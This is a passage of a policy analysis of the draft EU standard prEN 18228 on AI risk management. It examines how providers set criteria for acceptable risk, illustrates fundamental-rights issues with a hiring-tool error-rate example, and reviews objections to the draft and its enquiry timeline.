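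In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them (summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). However, when the Commission replied in February, it had not yet cited any standard under the AI Act, so its account of the final review described what it planned to do.

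Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Unless practice changes, the public will be able to request a cited standard and read its clauses on acceptable risk, but may not be able to find out how the experts arrived at them.

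## How the draft standard treats acceptable risk

JTC 21's draft standard, prEN 18228, "AI Risk Management", went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. According to its scope, the standard leaves the level of acceptable risk to each provider, which must draw up "objective criteria" for accepting risks. The standard is not intended for managing risks faced by organisations. This limit addresses the JRC's main complaint about ISO/IEC 23894.

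The draft's introduction also specifies who decides whether residual risks are acceptable, which Article 9 does not. The provider "makes evaluations of the acceptability of the residual risks" and, taking account of the state of the art, determines whether the system is suitable for the market. A company that sells a hiring tool would therefore set the criteria for acceptable risk and also decide whether its own tool meets them.

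### From management policy to final judgement

DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft from €173.40, but the free samples end partway through the definitions. The clause headings show the order in which the work is done.

Clause 4.2.2 covers the management policy for establishing the criteria, and clause 4.4 covers the criteria themselves. Clause 4.4 contains general requirements (4.4.1), a process for setting and updating criteria for residual risk (4.4.2), and a separate process for the overall residual risk (4.4.3). The separation matters because small risks can fall on the same people. A hiring tool might slightly undervalue foreign diplomas, career breaks and non-native writing. Each risk could look tolerable alone, but an immigrant returning from parental leave would face all three.

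With criteria in place, the provider identifies hazards and estimates the risks (clause 6), evaluates them (7), tests the system (8) and adopts control measures (9). It then evaluates each residual risk (9.3) and the system's overall residual risk (10). According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) by VDE, the German engineering association, which sells consulting on the subject, the system may go on the market only if the overall residual risk is acceptable. In that case, VDE writes, the provider documents the residual risks and discloses them in the instructions for use.

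A standard could fix a level of acceptable risk, criteria or a process, and the draft clearly contains a process. Whether it also contains criteria depends mostly on clause 4.4.1, where JTC 21 could limit what a provider may choose. The scope imposes one limit, that the criteria be objective, which could mean two things. A criterion is objective in a weak sense if any two auditors would apply it in the same way, as they would with "Fewer than 2.5% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected". That criterion would be objective in a stronger sense only if there were good grounds, independent of the provider's interests, for choosing 2.5% over 1.5%.

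Annex D, which is one page long, covers objective evidence for the criteria. The draft defines such evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data can show how often a tool rejects qualified people, how rejection harms them and how well competing tools perform, but not how many wrongful rejections are tolerable. Data can still show that a limit is so loose that any competent developer could do better.

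### The current values of society

JTC 21 defines acceptable risk as the level accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". The wording comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to safety standards that also supplied the draft's definitions of risk and residual risk. Under this definition, a provider can't make a risk acceptable just by being willing to take it.

But the provider still has to find out what society accepts. A maker of power saws can look to decades of accident law and established practice, while a maker of hiring software has much less guidance. Values may also differ between Germany and Greece, or between employers and applicants.

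The draft standard defines consultation as seeking views before a decision, and a note calls it "useful" when defining acceptability criteria. The draft also defines "proxies" as representatives of affected groups, such as advocacy organisations and ombudspersons. A provider can start from these definitions, but they do not by themselves oblige anyone to consult.

In this definition, a society's values are better read as including its laws and the rights it guarantees. Taken literally, the definition would treat a risk of age discrimination as "accepted" if most people in a country were content for employers to favour younger applicants, and fundamental rights exist partly to protect people from such majorities. The broader reading rules out some choices, but the provider must still look to the law for an acceptable level of risk, and the law does not set one.

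### Why rights fit badly on a risk scale

The draft defines harm more broadly than is usual in product safety. JTC 21 added "interference with fundamental rights" to injury and damage to health. An interference is an impairment of the protection a right provides and, according to a note, need not cause any material or immaterial detriment. Reading another person's private information without consent is an interference even if nothing follows from it. Affected people's perceptions can count as evidence but are not decisive, since people may not know that a system is monitoring them.

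Under this definition, a tool that marks down an applicant because of her ethnicity harms her even if a better employer hires her the next day. This suits the purpose of Article 9 but makes it harder to assess severity, the other half of the risk calculation. The draft defines severity as a "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard", so an interference without further consequences would seem to have none, which would defeat the purpose of counting it as harm. A provider could instead measure how far the protection fell and for how many people. The draft permits this, since severity need not be a number, but the definition provides no method for doing so.

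JTC 21 also distinguishes between absolute and qualified rights. No one may limit an absolute right, such as the prohibition of torture, even in a state of emergency. A qualified right, such as privacy, allows limitations, but under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights these must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

Risk managers often use a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other, and mark each cell as acceptable or unacceptable. For qualified rights, such a grid can give the wrong answer because it doesn't record whether an interference is justified. A tax authority that collects income data from every taxpayer is certain to interfere with their privacy, and may do so lawfully. A hiring tool that secretly reads the private messages of 1 applicant in 10,000 interferes very rarely, but with no justification.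 Ranked by probability, the tax authority looks far worse.

Absolute rights raise a different problem, because under a grid even a grave harm normally counts as acceptable if it is improbable enough. Suppose an error in an AI tool for assessing asylum claims could contribute to returning someone to a country where they face torture. No probability of torture seems acceptable, yet the provider cannot prove the probability is zero. It may help to distinguish a system that violates the right when working as designed, which no provider may accept, from a remote chance of failure that remains after every feasible safeguard. That distinction concerns design and responsibility, so it also needs a rule outside the grid.

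The draft also has a category of "privately enforceable" rights, which bind companies as well as states. According to its notes, anti-discrimination laws are one source of these obligations. These rights are likely to be the most important ones for a private maker of hiring software.

JTC 21 has recognised the problem, and Annex C has five pages on fundamental rights, covering how their protection varies and how to establish acceptability criteria for interferences. However, Annexes C and D are both "informative", meaning they offer guidance and set no requirements. Unless the numbered clauses make parts of Annex C binding, a provider could disregard it and still conform to the standard.

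### One hiring tool, two verdicts

Suppose that a hiring tool screens 10,000 qualified applicants and wrongly rejects 220 of them.

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly rejected | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Error rate | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

One provider accepts an overall error rate below 2.5%, and the tool passes. Another accepts a gap between groups of at most half a percentage point, and the same tool fails because its gap is a full point. Both criteria are objective in the weak sense that the providers could have written them down before testing and applied them correctly.

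Each criterion misses some failures. Group A makes up 80% of the applicants and dominates the overall rate, so the error rate for group B could rise to 4%, twice that of group A, and the tool would still pass the first test with 2.4%. The second test measures only the gap between the groups, which the provider could narrow to half a point by raising group A's error rate to 2.5%. That would wrongly reject 40 more people in group A without helping anyone in group B. It would also raise the overall rate to 2.6%, which fails the first test, so a provider that had to meet both criteria could not do this.

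The choice of metric matters as much as the limit. If a system passes 98% of qualified applicants in group A and 97% in group B, the pass rates look nearly equal, but qualified applicants in group B are 1.5 times as likely to be wrongly rejected. A provider that chooses its own metric can choose the one that makes its system look fairer.

The measured gap is also uncertain. If these applicants are a random sample of those the tool will screen, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The groups very probably face different error rates, but the true gap could be under half a point. The tool fails if the provider must show that the gap is within its limit, but there is not enough evidence to fail it if an authority must show that the gap exceeds the limit. A usable criterion must therefore specify a confidence level and whether the provider or the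 authority has the burden of proof.

Several further rules could decide between the two providers:

- EU equality law prohibits practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. If group B is such a group, a good overall rate is no defence, although the law sets no fixed gap.
- A criterion based on the state of the art would fail the tool if good current practice could halve the gap without raising anyone's error rate.
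- The standard could require a separate limit for unequal treatment, so that a low overall rate could not compensate for it. The draft's separate criteria for residual risks and overall residual risk point this way, but a provider could still set the separate limit at two points.
- JTC 21 is writing another standard, prEN 18283, with measures and requirements for managing bias, ETUC reports. It could prescribe the metric, and a standard for recruitment alone could prescribe the limit too.

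Only the last of these would give every provider of hiring tools the same number.

### Objections to criteria set by providers

The most obvious objection is that providers would judge their own products. A company that has spent two years on a hiring tool has a strong interest in finding its residual risk acceptable, and if the tool fails to meet the criterion, relaxing the criterion may be cheaper than fixing the tool. Clause 4.4.2 provides for updating the criteria, which is sensible when knowledge improves but could also make it easier to relax them to fit the product.

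Supporters can reply that the draft provides for a management policy and a risk management file, so an authority can see when a company changed a limit and ask why. This should deter the crudest abuses. But the AI Act does not require an outside body to assess recruitment tools before they go on the market, so any such check would usually come after people had started using them.

If providers set the criteria, much of the decision also moves from JTC 21 to individual companies, where civil society groups may have no say. These groups, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, have a voice in the committee. The European Commission pointed to their involvement when it replied to the complaint that large companies dominate JTC 21. It also defended a central role for industry, on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the standards' main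 users. Mandatory consultation with affected groups would partly address the loss of representation.

Another objection is that a company must not trade people's rights against its costs. Fixing the gap in the hiring example might cost €500,000, but the 60 people wrongly rejected in group B receive none of the savings from not fixing it. Still, refusing to consider cost at all is also difficult, because a provider can nearly always buy a little more safety.

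In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino examined the Commission's original proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They considered that test unworkable and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and allowed providers to weigh costs and benefits. They also argued that judgements about which risks are acceptable need civic legitimacy, which should come from regulators' guidance or involvement and real input from the people affected.

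The final Act limits the duty to reduce risks by design to what is "technically feasible", and does not mention cost. That makes it harder to defend judging acceptable risk by cost, at least where a better design exists. The point about legitimacy applies to the draft because a provider may be able to judge what is reasonable, but it needs some authority beyond its own to impose the result on job applicants.

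Auditors have the more practical complaint that if every provider sets its own limit, they can check whether a hiring tool meets its maker's criterion but not whether it is safer than a rival's. A conscientious provider with a strict limit may fail its own test while a careless one passes. The standard could address much of this without setting a level of acceptable risk if it required all providers of hiring tools to report the same metrics, such as wrongful rejection rates by group. Buyers and authorities could then compare products even if the limits differed. JTC 21 is also preparing a checklist for AI risk management, which is listed by Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's quality portal. The checklist would be a technical report, so it would not contain requirements.

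The main defence of the draft is that no single level of acceptable risk fits every use. Product-safety standards also commonly let the manufacturer set the level, and the draft's sentence on objective criteria closely follows the scope of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

This is a good argument against one number for all AI systems, but a weaker one against limits for particular uses or minimum criteria that every provider must include. The comparison with medical devices is also imperfect, because a patient usually accepts a device's risks in the hope of benefiting from it, whereas a qualified applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects bears the risk while the employer gets the benefit.

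### The enquiry and the publication date

The Swedish standards body, SIS (2026), accepted comments on the draft until 1 July, and its Finnish counterpart, SFS (2026), until 9 July. DIN, the German body, held an enquiry on a German and English version from 11 September to 11 November. As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the enquiry or of any vote.

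Neither the Commission nor the JRC appears to have commented publicly on this draft, which JTC 21 finalised ten months after the Commission's review of February 2025.

CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional measure for AI standards in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If an enquiry is positive, they skip the final vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version. A national body that approved the risk management draft but asked for stricter rules on acceptability might therefore have to wait for a second edition.

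A negative result would give critics an earlier chance. The draft standard on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026 because both the number of countries in favour and their weighted population were too low. ETUC says the draft attracted 1,288 comments, which JTC 21 reviewed before proceeding. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

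iTeh's catalogue listed 30 March 2027 as the publication date for the risk management standard. That is a month after the Commission's 2025 request expires and about eight months before Article 9 begins to apply to hiring tools.
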